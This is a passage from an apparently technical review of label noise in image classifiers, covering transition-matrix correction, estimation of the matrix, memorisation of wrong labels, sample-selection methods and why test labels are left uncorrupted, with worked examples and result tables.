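When r is above 50%, the labels alone are not enough to tell which class is which. At r = 60%, most cats are labeled "dog" and most dogs are labeled "cat". A dataset with r = 40% and the two class names swapped would look exactly the same. Zhou and colleagues argue more generally that, without outside knowledge, a method that found the right classes when wrong labels dominate would get them wrong in the ordinary case, where correct labels do. They therefore require correct labels to dominate, a condition they call "clean-labels-domination". Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy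 Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, use the term "class-preserving" for nearly the same condition. Their example of a violation is wolves that annotators label "dog" more often than "wolf".

Experiments usually stay a little below the 50% limit. *SemiNLL* uses asymmetric rates from 10% to 40%, *Manifold DivideMix* uses 10%, 30% and 40%, and *Co-teaching* (2018) includes pair flipping at 45%. One reason for caution near 50% is that chance can bring some classes to the limit even when the overall rate is below it. At 45%, a CIFAR-100 class has on average 275 correct labels and 225 wrong ones. But if the program flips each label independently, about one of the 100 classes will end up with at least as many wrong labels as right ones. At 40% this almost never happens.

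The 50% limit also assumes that the image's class is certain. Suppose a picture has a 0.8 probability of showing a truck and a 0.2 probability of showing an automobile. At r = 40%, its label is "truck" with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and "automobile" with probability 0.52, so the most likely label is wrong even though r is within the limit. At this noise rate, the same happens to every truck-or-automobile image whose probability of being a truck is between 50% and 83%. Symmetric noise below its threshold never changes which label is most likely.

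These ambiguous images matter for a result in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that, with unlimited data, a network trained on noisy labels without correction loses accuracy only on images where the noise has changed the most likely class. Correcting for the noise can therefore improve accuracy only on those images.

The guarantee for symmetric losses, such as mean absolute error, also requires more assumptions under asymmetric noise. It holds if some network can reach zero expected loss on clean labels and the true label remains the most common. Zhou and colleagues show that a wider family of losses works under similar conditions. If cats are labelled "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40% of the time, these losses are lowest on average when the network gives "cat" a probability of 1, whereas cross-entropy is lowest at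 0.6.

### Backward correction

If researchers know T, they can build it into the training. Patrini and colleagues describe two ways to do so, and both are easiest to follow with two classes. Take cats and dogs with r = 40%:

| True class | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| dog | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of T, which here has 3 on the diagonal and −2 elsewhere. If the recorded label is "cat", the corrected loss is

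3 × (loss for "cat") − 2 × (loss for "dog").

Suppose the network gives a cat photograph a probability of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. The losses are then:

| Loss | If labelled "cat" | If labelled "dog" | Average over noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.984 |
| Backward correction | −4.289 | 6.697 | 0.105 |
| Forward correction | 0.545 | 0.868 | 0.674 |

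The average weights the losses for the two labels by the labels' probabilities for a cat, 0.6 and 0.4. Under backward correction, the average is 0.105, the same loss the network would have had on the true label. If the losses for all possible labels are written as a list, averaging over the random flips multiplies that list by T. The correction has already multiplied it by the inverse of T, so the two cancel. This works for any loss and any network output, and it extends the two-class correction of Natarajan and colleagues to K classes.

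But this correction is unstable. The two corrected losses in the example differ by 11, while the quantity they estimate is 0.105. The coefficients also grow in magnitude as r approaches 50%, from 1.33 and −0.33 at r = 20% to 3 and −2 at 40%, and 5.5 and −4.5 at 45%. At 50%, the two rows of the matrix are identical, so it has no inverse. One-way changes such as truck → automobile cause less trouble because their part of the matrix has an inverse at any r below 100%. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the identity matrix, which represents no noise, before inverting it.

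A negative coefficient also lets the network lower its loss by memorising labels. For a photograph labelled "cat", it can push the corrected loss towards minus infinity by moving the probability of "dog" closer and closer to zero. For this reason, Feng and colleagues leave backward correction out of their main analysis.

### Forward correction

Forward correction keeps the same loss function but changes the prediction. It multiplies the network's class probabilities by T to predict the noisy label, then compares this prediction with the recorded label. (If the true-class probabilities are in a column, the calculation uses the transpose of T.) In the example, the probability of the label "cat" is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and the probability of "dog" is 0.42. If the photograph is labeled "dog", the loss is 0.868, compared with 2.303 without the correction. At test time, researchers skip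 the multiplication and use the network's probabilities directly.

Forward correction has a weaker property than backward correction because it preserves only the best network, not the average loss, which is 0.674 after correction and 0.105 on clean labels. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the actual ones. Cats are labeled "cat" and "dog" in the ratio 60 to 40, and the multiplied prediction matches this ratio only when the network gives "cat" a probability of 1. More generally, if T has an inverse, only one set of class probabilities produces the right label probabilities. The proof assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent those class probabilities.

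The correction also reduces the effect of a wrong label. If the recorded label is "dog", the current prediction and T together imply a probability of 0.36 / 0.42 = 0.86 that the photograph shows a cat. Training then moves the network's probability for cat from 0.90 towards 0.86, whereas ordinary cross-entropy moves it towards 0, so the gradient on the cat score is 21 times smaller with the correction.

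Patrini and colleagues compared the two corrections at r = 60%, beyond the limit:

| Dataset and network | No noise, cross-entropy | 60%, cross-entropy | 60%, backward, known T | 60%, forward, known T | 60%, forward, estimated T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 97.9 | 53.0 | 93.0 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 14 layers | 87.8 | 57.6 | 75.2 | 84.5 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 90.1 | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 77.6 |
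| CIFAR-100, 44 layers | 68.5 | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 15.9 |

Forward correction with the true matrix removed nearly all of the damage. Backward correction has a stronger guarantee but did worse, and Patrini and colleagues attribute this to the matrix inversion or to the way it changes the loss. The CIFAR results come from single runs, but these differences are too large for that to matter much.

At r = 60%, most images of an affected class have the wrong label. The known matrix gives the method this information, which the labels alone could not provide. The last column shows the results when the method had to estimate the matrix from the noisy data.

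### Estimating T from confident predictions

Patrini and colleagues estimate T in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the noisy labels, so that it predicts the probability of each label.
2. For each class, find the image with the highest predicted probability of that class's label, and assume that it certainly belongs to the class. Later papers call such an image an anchor point.
3. Use the predicted label probabilities for that image as the class's row of T.

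If the chosen cat photograph has predicted probabilities of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", those probabilities become the cat row. The method needs no correct labels, but it assumes that every class has an unmistakable example and that the network's probabilities are accurate. Patrini and colleagues usually chose the image at the 97th percentile of predicted probability for the class, to avoid relying on an extreme value. This worked very poorly on CIFAR-100, so there they used the image with the highest probability.

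Across their experiments, using the estimated matrix instead of the true one lowered accuracy by a median of 10 points. The worst case was CIFAR-100 at r = 60%, where accuracy fell from 68.4% to 15.9%, below the uncorrected result. They attribute this to high noise combined with only 500 images per class. But more images would not have solved the problem. At r = 60%, the images most likely to be labeled "dolphin" are beavers, so step 2 picks a beaver to represent dolphins even if the network's probabilities are perfect. Every class in CIFAR-100 is part of a cycle of label flips like this, but only cats and dogs are in CIFAR-10, which fits the much smaller loss of accuracy there.

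The same confusion can arise below 50% if the estimates are poor. *Co-teaching* reports that on MNIST with 45% pair flipping, an ordinary network scored 56.52% and forward correction scored 0.24%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the corrected network must have learned to tell the digits apart but mislabeled almost all of them. An estimated matrix that swapped the probabilities of the right and wrong labels would have this effect, and at 45% noise those probabilities are only 0.55 and 0.45.

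de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, trace the weakness to reliance on single images. A network's probability for one image can be far off, and in theory this error may shrink very slowly with more data when each image has many pixels. They instead train a classifier to select a group of images that mostly carry a given label, with a minimum size for the group. They then count the labels within it on data kept separate from that training. On MNIST, the error of their estimate kept falling as the training set grew, while the error of the anchor method levelled off.

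Their error bound also shows why rates near 50% are hard. One part of it comes from images in the group that belong to another class, and the bound multiplies this part by

2 / (T_jj − the highest probability that any other class receives label j).

For cats and dogs, the multiplier is 3.3 at r = 20%, 10 at 40%, 20 at 45% and infinite at 50%. The method must also train separate classifiers for every class, so it is slow when there are many classes.

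Another approach, used in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), is to select images whose labels are probably correct, train a model on them, and use the model's predictions in place of the unknown true labels when estimating T. The estimate then depends on how well the images were selected, and selecting correctly labelled images is itself one of the main problems in the field.

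At 40% noise, estimating the transition matrix can work quite well. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with forward correction on CIFAR-10, using the standard map to corrupt the labels. The networks scored 87.5% with the true matrix and 85.5% with an estimated one.

### When the true matrix is not enough

Researchers have often blamed the weak results of correction methods on poor estimates of T. Feng and colleagues tested this by giving forward correction the exact matrix. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy peaked early and then fell, and after long training it was no better than without correction.

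The cause is again that each training image has one fixed label. For a photograph labelled "dog" in the two-class example, the forward loss is

−ln(0.4 × probability of cat + 0.6 × probability of dog).

For that single label, the loss is lowest when the network gives "dog" a probability of 1. The 60 to 40 ratio affects what the network learns only if it has to make similar predictions for similar photographs. Once it can fit each photograph separately, it minimises the loss by memorising every label, just as in ordinary training. Feng and colleagues prove that the two methods end at about the same accuracy under symmetric noise. Their reasoning also applies to the standard asymmetric maps when r is below 50%, because each label is then more likely for its own class than for any other.

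How soon this happens depends on the training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, forward correction scored only half a point below its early-stopped result of 88.0% after 200 epochs. With 80% symmetric noise, the gap was 3.6 points.

Methods that limit memorisation make the correction more useful. Feng and colleagues combined it with a network pretrained without labels and with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. At 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the combination scored 93.1%, compared with 87.2% for forward correction alone and 93.4% for DivideMix, a strong method that separates probably correct labels from probably wrong ones. Pretraining and Mixup also help on their own, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the correction.

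Zhang and colleagues also use the implied probabilities of the true class, such as the 0.86 for cat above. When these clearly favour a class other than the recorded one, their method pushes the network towards that class. This raised accuracy from 87.5% to 90.2%. To test how much T contributes to the choice of class, they looked at about 3,180 training images where the most probable class with T differed from the network's own first choice. The class chosen with T was correct for 74.6% of these images, and the network's choice for 60.8%.

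### A benchmark that fits the method

Forward and backward correction assume class-conditional noise, which is guaranteed when experimenters draw the noise from a matrix T. If they also supply T to the method, the method uses information that no one has for a naturally mislabelled dataset. The near-perfect results with known T show that the mathematics works, but they are a poor guide to accuracy on data where the matrix is unknown and may not describe the errors.

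Bae, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *From Noisy Prediction to True Label*, give the example of a handwritten 3 that looks like a 5 and is more likely than other 3s to receive the wrong label. Their experiments compare forward correction with ordinary cross-entropy under three kinds of noise, each at 40%. In the table, the first figure is for cross-entropy and the second for forward correction:

| Noise | Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
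|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | 77.3 / 79.2 | 71.4 / 70.1 |
| Instance-dependent | 52.1 / 56.9 | 53.9 / 54.5 |
| Instance-dependent, with similar classes | 67.3 / 69.5 | 61.8 / 63.5 |

Forward correction gained least under asymmetric noise on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse than no correction. It should have gained most under this noise if its main advantage were fitting the assumption. The large advantage in Patrini and colleagues' experiments therefore seems to depend on knowing the matrix T as well as on having the right kind of noise. Comparisons of methods should state whether each method received the true T, an estimate or only the noisy labels.

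## What do the two kinds of noise do to a trained network?

A large network can eventually memorise both symmetric and asymmetric noise. They differ mainly in how far the true class stays ahead of the runner-up class during training. That margin also determines how easily a program can pick out the wrong labels.

### Networks can fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced all the training labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones. They drew the labels once and kept the training settings they had used for the true labels. The results, in per cent, were:

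| Network | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100.0 | 9.78 | 85.75 |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 99.82 | 9.86 | 76.07 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 10.48 | 52.39 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 99.34 | 10.61 | 50.51 |

Guessing among ten equally common classes gives 10% accuracy, so the networks had learned nothing that helped with new images. Yet the small Inception network fitted both random and true labels perfectly, and training on random labels took only moderately longer. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels in 1,000 classes.

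Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 values each, that is 103,072 parameters, while the small Inception network had 1.65 million.

They then corrupted only some of the labels, using the inclusive convention. The networks still fitted every training set perfectly, but test error rose steadily towards 90%. How to interpret this rise depends on whether they corrupted the test labels too.

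Experiments with fully random labels need the inclusive convention. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, replaced every MNIST training label under each convention. With inclusive replacement, test accuracy was 10.1%, as expected from guessing. With exclusive replacement, it was 0.5%, because the noise rate was then above the 90% threshold and the network learned to avoid the correct class.

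### General patterns first, wrong labels later

The random-label experiments did not settle whether networks also memorise ordinary data image by image. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found evidence that they do not. They trained a network for a single epoch from each of 100 random starting points. With real labels, the network consistently got some images right and others wrong across these runs, as expected if some images fit a shared pattern better than others. With random labels, how often the network got an image right varied much less from image to image.

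They also randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the network fitted the noise. Over the same period, imperceptible pixel changes could alter the prediction for more and more validation images. This suggests that the network was drawing increasingly intricate boundaries between classes to fit the wrong labels.

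Baygorrea and Gomes followed the same process in more detail. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST with exclusive symmetric noise, ten times at each rate, and measured accuracy on clean test labels:

| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when half the wrong labels were memorised | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | – | 98.5% |
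| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 18 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 20 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 21 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 23 | 20.0% |

With 40% noise, the network predicted the true digit for 95.7% of the mislabelled training images at epoch 5. By epoch 200, it reproduced the wrong label for 98% of them.

Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, explain this order by how strongly each example affects training. Suppose 60 of 100 similar cat photographs are labelled "cat" and the other 40 are mislabelled. If the network gives "cat" a probability of u, then under cross-entropy each correct label pushes the cat score up with strength 1 − u, and each wrong label pushes it down with strength u. At u = 0.1, the upward push is 60 × 0.9 = 54 and the downward push is 40 × 0.1 = 4, so the network quickly learns to predict "cat" for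 all 100 photographs, including the mislabelled ones.

The two pushes balance at u = 0.6. Memorisation begins there, because the network can lower its loss further only by telling the photographs apart, and each wrong label now pushes harder than each correct one. Liu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier goes through the same two phases, early learning and then memorisation, when the number of input values is close to the number of examples, so the pattern is not peculiar to deep networks.

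The type of noise changes the margin during early learning. When the 40 wrong labels are spread over nine classes, the balance point is 0.6 for "cat" and about 0.044 for each other class. When all 40 are "dog", it is 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", so a small error in the network's estimate can put "dog" ahead.

Baygorrea and Gomes observed such errors after just one epoch. With 40% pair flipping on MNIST, the network predicted the wrong recorded label for 21% of the mislabelled images, compared with 0.8% under symmetric noise. It made the same mistake on about 19% of all images of those digits, whether or not their labels were wrong. The network had therefore learned part of the noise as a general rule, and memorisation cannot explain most of the errors.

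Networks can also fit wrong labels before correct ones, reversing the usual order. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports this for networks trained on modular arithmetic, where the task is to calculate a remainder. Each training step used the whole training set, and the wrong labels could have a larger effect per example. The evidence for early learning is much stronger for image classifiers, which normally train on small batches.

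The effect of label noise also depends on the size of the network. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on image data with added label noise. Test error fell, rose around the size at which a network could just fit the training set, and then fell again. Label noise made the peak more pronounced. One explanation is that a network of that size can fit the wrong labels only by distorting its predictions for other images, while a larger one can fit them with less disruption. Arpit and colleagues had suggested the same explanation after finding that the best network was larger for noisy MNIST than for clean MNIST, although they did not see this with random labels on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that error could fall, rise and fall again as a single large network trained, so a drop in clean test accuracy is not always permanent.

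### Adding random labels while keeping the correct ones

The results in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) seem hard to reconcile with all this memorisation. The researchers kept every correctly labelled training example and added α randomly labelled ones for each. On MNIST with α = 100, a convolutional network still scored 91% on clean test labels. On CIFAR-10 with α = 10, a 101-layer network scored 85%.

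At α = 100, each image of a 3 comes with one correct label and 100 random ones, about ten of which are also "3". The correct label therefore appears about 11 times in 101, and each wrong digit about ten times. The noise rate η is 89.1%, just below the 90% threshold for ten classes.

This procedure, called dilution, differs from the usual replacement of labels in the amount of data it leaves:

| MNIST with 89.1% wrong labels | Training examples | Correct labels |
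|---|---|---|
| Dilution, α = 100 | 6,060,000 | about 660,000 |
| Replacement | 60,000 | about 6,500 |

Dilution and replacement have the same transition matrix here, but dilution leaves a hundred times as many correct labels. Dilution tests whether a large, badly labelled collection can still be useful if it contains enough correct labels. Replacement measures how much accuracy a network loses when some labels in a fixed-size dataset are made wrong, so it combines the harm from adding wrong labels and losing correct ones.

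Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels does more damage than adding wrong ones. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found the same on ImageNet, where removing half the images reduced accuracy more than putting them back with wrong labels did.

The number of correct labels also explains why the dilution results do not contradict the experiments with random labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed 2,000 certainly correct labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50, so the requirement grew roughly in proportion to α. At α = 100 it would be at least 20,000. Replacing labels in the ordinary MNIST training set until 89.1% are wrong is equivalent to having 594 certainly correct labels at α = 100, which is far too few. When all the labels are random, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, there is no correct signal to recover, however large the dataset.

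Dilution also makes memorisation harder. Rolnick and colleagues mostly reused the same images for the noisy examples, so the network saw each image many times with conflicting labels and could not fit them all. Within a batch, the effects of the random labels roughly cancel, leaving a weak push towards the correct class, which is why larger batches made the networks more robust. In a check on a small part of MNIST, using different images for the noisy examples gave almost the same accuracy. That check does not cover the most extreme dilution, because MNIST has only enough other images for 23 noisy examples per clean one.

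A further test on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels per clean one, made some wrong digits more common than others, up to the point where the most common wrong label was as frequent as the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise until the two labels were almost equally common. Whether the most common wrong digit resembled the true one made little difference. This noise was milder than asymmetric noise that sends every error in a class to a single other class, because the errors still covered several digits.

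The added images can also come from outside the dataset's classes. When Rolnick and colleagues added randomly labelled CIFAR-100 images to CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only about half as much as it did with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. Adding images made of random pixels had no noticeable effect.

### Memorised noise reappears on new images

If a network memorises wrong labels, what does it predict for new images? Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, claim that it reproduces the transition matrix:

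probability of predicting class j for a new image of true class i = T_ij.

If 40% of the training cats are labeled "dog", the network will call about 40% of new cats dogs, so its clean test accuracy will be 1 − η.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the most similar training image, shows how this can happen. If the training image most similar to a new cat image always shows another cat, the prediction is in effect a random draw from the labels of the training cats. A classifier that took a vote among many similar images would predict "cat" almost every time.

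The claim assumes that the training and test images are independent draws from the same source and that the network has enough capacity. Chen and colleagues support it with experiments, not a proof. They split a corrupted CIFAR-10 dataset in half, trained a 110-layer network on one half and examined its predictions on the other. With 70% symmetric noise, the fraction of each true class that the network predicted as each class closely matched T. The network fitted only 58% of its training labels, because random cropping and flipping made memorisation harder. Since only 30% of the labels were correct, it must still have fitted many wrong ones.

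In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) found a similar pattern when the labels did not name the affected class. They labelled CIFAR-10 images only as "animal" or "object", then changed the label of 30% of the cats to "object". A network that fitted every training label misclassified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects, while its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected. They proved a version of this result for nearest-neighbour classifiers, but it remains a conjecture for neural networks.

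Later results allow a direct check of the 1 − η rule. Oyen, Kucer and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, flipped labels in each CIFAR-10 class to the one other class that looked most similar by an automatic measure. The table compares their results for ordinary training with those of Baygorrea and Gomes and with the cross-entropy scores that Liu and colleagues list, most of which come from Zhang and Sabuncu:

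| Clean test accuracy (%) | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by 1 − η | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Baygorrea and Gomes, MNIST, symmetric | 85.5 | 65.9 | 43.0 | 20.0 |
| Oyen and colleagues, CIFAR-10, one wrong class | 78.2 | 58.9 | 35.3 | 15.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, symmetric | 87.0 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 53.8 |

The first two sets of results are within six points of the prediction, while the last is up to 34 points above it. A network will exceed the prediction if training ends before it has memorised its labels or if something in the training keeps it from fitting them. The rule therefore best describes where long training without safeguards tends to end.

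A network that makes mistakes even without added noise should score somewhat lower, at roughly 1 − η times its noise-free accuracy. This estimate is within two percentage points of the measured accuracy at both 30% and 60% noise for the networks that Ghosh and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. Their MNIST networks scored much higher than the estimate, so it is not reliable across datasets.

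The rule gives the same average accuracy for symmetric and asymmetric noise if both corrupt the same share of labels, but the errors are distributed differently across classes. With the standard CIFAR-10 map at r = 40%, an otherwise perfect network that reproduced T would correctly classify 60% of cats, dogs, birds, deer and trucks and all images of the other five classes, for an average of 80%. Symmetric noise with 20% wrong labels would also give 80%, but with the errors spread evenly over all ten classes.

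### Choosing which labels to trust

Chen and colleagues used their claim to calculate how well a program can identify correct labels. They split the training set in half, trained a network on one half, and kept the examples in the other half whose recorded label matched the network's prediction. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

Consider an image of true class i. Under the claim, both the recorded label and the network's prediction are draws from row i of T, and they are independent because the network did not train on that image. The program keeps the image with a correct label when both draws are i, which has probability T_ii². It keeps the image with a wrong label when both draws are the same wrong class j, which has probability T_ij². The share of kept labels that are correct, called precision, is therefore

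T_ii² / Σ_j T_ij².

With symmetric noise at 40% and ten classes, this gives

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²/9) = 0.36 / 0.378 = 95%.

If every class instead has its errors concentrated on one other class, it gives

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 = 69%.

In both cases, the program keeps 60% of the correctly labelled images. The difference comes from the wrong labels. The network's errors often match them when only one error is possible, but rarely when there are nine.

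| Noise rate | Precision, symmetric, ten classes | Precision, one wrong class for every true class |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 94% |
| 40% | 95% | 69% |
| 60% | 80% | 31% |

When 60% of labels are flipped to a single wrong class, selection lowers the share of correct labels below the original 40%. The standard CIFAR-10 map at r = 40% is less severe because half the classes keep all their labels. Precision after selection is 89% overall, but only 69% among images labelled "cat" or "dog".

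These figures assume that the network fully reproduces the noise. A network still in the early-learning phase can do better, because its predictions match the true class more often than the recorded labels do. Chen and colleagues saw this when they used a smaller network and trained it for only 50 epochs. After four rounds of selection at 50% symmetric noise, they had kept about 90% of the correct labels, and about 90% of the labels they kept were correct. The formula for a single round predicts the same precision, but with only half of the correct labels kept.

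Many methods use the loss instead of a held-out prediction. Small-loss selection treats training examples with low loss as correctly labelled and discounts the rest. It relies on early learning, when the network fits correct labels better than wrong ones. *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls this principle a cornerstone of methods for noisy labels.

Small-loss selection has more trouble with asymmetric noise for much the same reason. Suppose that after early learning the network's outputs for cats match the shares of the noisy labels. At 40% noise, the cross-entropy losses are:

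| Recorded label of a cat | Symmetric noise | All errors labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| a wrong label | 3.11 | 0.92 |

Under symmetric noise, wrong labels have much higher losses than correct ones. When the noise is asymmetric and every mislabelled cat is labelled "dog", the gap is small enough that a correctly labelled but unusual cat can easily have a higher loss than a mislabelled one.

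Co-teaching trains two networks. In each batch, each network picks the examples with the smallest losses and passes them to the other network, which trains on them. The number of examples passed on depends on the noise rate, which is normally unknown outside controlled experiments. DivideMix also uses two networks, but it fits a statistical model that separates low losses from high ones to decide which labels are probably correct. It then uses the remaining images in a semi-supervised method, which can learn from them without relying on their labels.

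Chen and colleagues tested Co-teaching on CIFAR-10 with and without first selecting examples by their own method. Accuracy on clean test labels was:

| Method | Symmetric 20% | Symmetric 50% | Symmetric 80% | Asymmetric 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | 89.1% | 82.1% | 16.2% | 84.6% |
| Co-teaching after selection | 89.7% | 84.8% | 52.3% | 86.0% |

Selecting examples first helped most at 80% noise, where Co-teaching alone almost failed.

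Liu and colleagues point out that selection favours easy examples, from which the network has little left to learn, and that the selected images may be too uniform to represent the whole dataset. Their alternative keeps every example but adds a term to the loss that holds the network close to its earlier predictions. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy over cross-entropy from 53.8% to 73.9% with 80% symmetric noise, and from 80.1% to 90.1% with 40% asymmetric noise.

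### The shape of the noise

Symmetric noise and noise with a single wrong class are two ends of a range. Oyen and colleagues describe the cases between them by the spread s, the number of wrong classes that share a class's errors. If they share them equally, the true label remains the most common as long as

η < s/(s + 1).

The noise limit, which Oyen and colleagues call the tipping point, is 50% when errors go to one wrong class, 67% for two wrong classes, 83% for five, and 90% for symmetric noise on ten classes. Adding classes to a dataset raises this limit only if the errors also spread over more classes.

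They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and several methods for noisy labels. One of these, CleanLab, removes labels that are probably wrong before training. The columns give the noise rate and the spread:

| Clean test accuracy (%) | 40%, s = 1 | 40%, s = 2 | 40%, s = 5 | 60%, s = 1 | 60%, s = 2 | 60%, s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.9 | 63.5 | 66.9 | 35.3 | 40.6 | 48.7 |
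| CleanLab | 83.4 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 21.7 | 73.1 | 81.7 |
| Mixup | 77.8 | 86.3 | 85.0 | 12.3 | 64.3 | 76.0 |
| Co-teaching | 67.8 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 22.8 | 43.3 | 50.2 |

Only the 60% column with a single wrong class is past its tipping point. All three methods did worse than ordinary training there, though they did better at 40%. A network that reproduces T loses accuracy steadily as the noise increases and has no tipping point. Methods that help a network settle on the most common label keep accuracy high while that label is correct, but lower it once that label is wrong.

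Co-teaching's scores also depend heavily on the set-up. At 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues reported 84.6% and Oyen and colleagues reported 67.8%, both with 32-layer networks. The choice of class pairs and the training settings can evidently matter as much as the nominal noise rate.

Oyen and colleagues also varied which images within a class received wrong labels. On artificial two-dimensional data, the most damaging choice was to flip the clearest examples of each class to their next most likely class. This reduced accuracy substantially even at noise rates of 10% and 20%. Noise can be low overall but high in one region of the data. If 10% of all labels are wrong and the wrong labels all fall within the same 15% of the examples, two-thirds of the labels in that region are wrong, and the network is likely to learn the wrong class there.

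On CIFAR-10, the effect was much weaker. Oyen and colleagues made an image's chance of a particular wrong label depend on how closely it resembled that class. Averaged over four methods and three spreads, accuracy was lower than under class-conditional noise by 0.2 points at a 20% noise rate and by 1.0 point at 40%. Some individual differences were larger. At 40% noise with two wrong classes, Mixup scored 86.3% under class-conditional noise and 78.3% when the noise depended on the image. But with a single wrong class at that rate, a network trained with symmetric cross-entropy scored 17 points higher under the image-dependent noise.

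## Why are the test labels left uncorrupted?

Researchers who add noise to training labels want to measure whether the network still learned the true classes, and corrupted test labels distort that measurement. Suppose a program changes the label of a test photograph of a cat from "cat" to "dog". A network that predicts "cat" is then marked wrong, and one that predicts "dog" is marked right. Cannings, Fan and Samworth define the problem the same way in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, where the training labels may be wrong but the task is still to predict the true class of a new example.

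The researchers in these experiments also had the correct test labels from the start, so using them takes no extra work. Corrupting them would lower every score, make differences between models harder to detect and, under asymmetric noise, sometimes rank the worse model first.

### A lower ceiling and smaller gaps

Let A be a model's clean test accuracy, and suppose symmetric noise has made a share η of the test labels wrong. A prediction can match a noisy label in two ways. Either the prediction is right and the label is unchanged, or the prediction is wrong and the label happens to have changed to the same wrong class. Adding the two probabilities gives

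noisy accuracy = A(1 − η) + (1 − A)η/(K − 1).

The formula assumes that, within each true class, label changes are independent of the model's predictions. A program that picks the changes at random guarantees this. It does not matter which wrong classes the model favours, because symmetric noise is equally likely to replace the true label with any of them.

With ten classes and η = 0.4, a perfect model scores only 60%. A model that is 95% accurate scores 57.2% and one that is 90% accurate scores 54.4%, so a gap of 5 points shrinks to 2.8. Random guessing still scores 10%. Other noise rates give:

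| Wrong test labels | Perfect model | 95% accurate model | 90% accurate model | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 5.0 points |
| 20% | 80.0% | 76.1% | 72.2% | 3.9 points |
| 40% | 60.0% | 57.2% | 54.4% | 2.8 points |
| 60% | 40.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% | 1.7 points |
| 80% | 20.0% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 0.6 points |

Noisy test labels would also make results at different noise rates hard to compare. A training method could score 76.1% at 20% noise and 38.3% at 60%, and seem to have failed badly, even though its accuracy on clean labels was 95% both times.

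An experiment by Cannings and colleagues shows how clean test labels help in comparing methods. They generated artificial data with two classes, one nine times as common as the other, and flipped each training label with probability 0.3. The best possible classifier has an error rate of 7.0% on the clean data. On test sets of 1,000 correctly labelled examples, two of their three methods came close to that rate as the training set grew, while linear discriminant analysis stayed clearly above it. If they had flipped 30% of the test labels too, the best possible error rate would have been 32.8%, and every difference in error rate between methods would have been 0.4 times as large.

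The noisy accuracy is a constant plus a multiple of A, which is the same relation that Ghosh and colleagues found between noisy and clean risk. Below the noise threshold, symmetric noise therefore preserves the order of the models on average. Anyone who knows η can also reverse the calculation:

A = (noisy accuracy − η/(K − 1)) / (1 − ηK/(K − 1)).

This formula converts 57.2% back to 95%, but only if η is correct. Suppose a program redraws 40% of the test labels under the inclusive convention, so that 36% are wrong. A model with 95% clean accuracy then scores 61%. If a researcher enters 0.4 for η instead of 0.36, the formula gives an impossible accuracy of 101.8%.

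### The cost in test images

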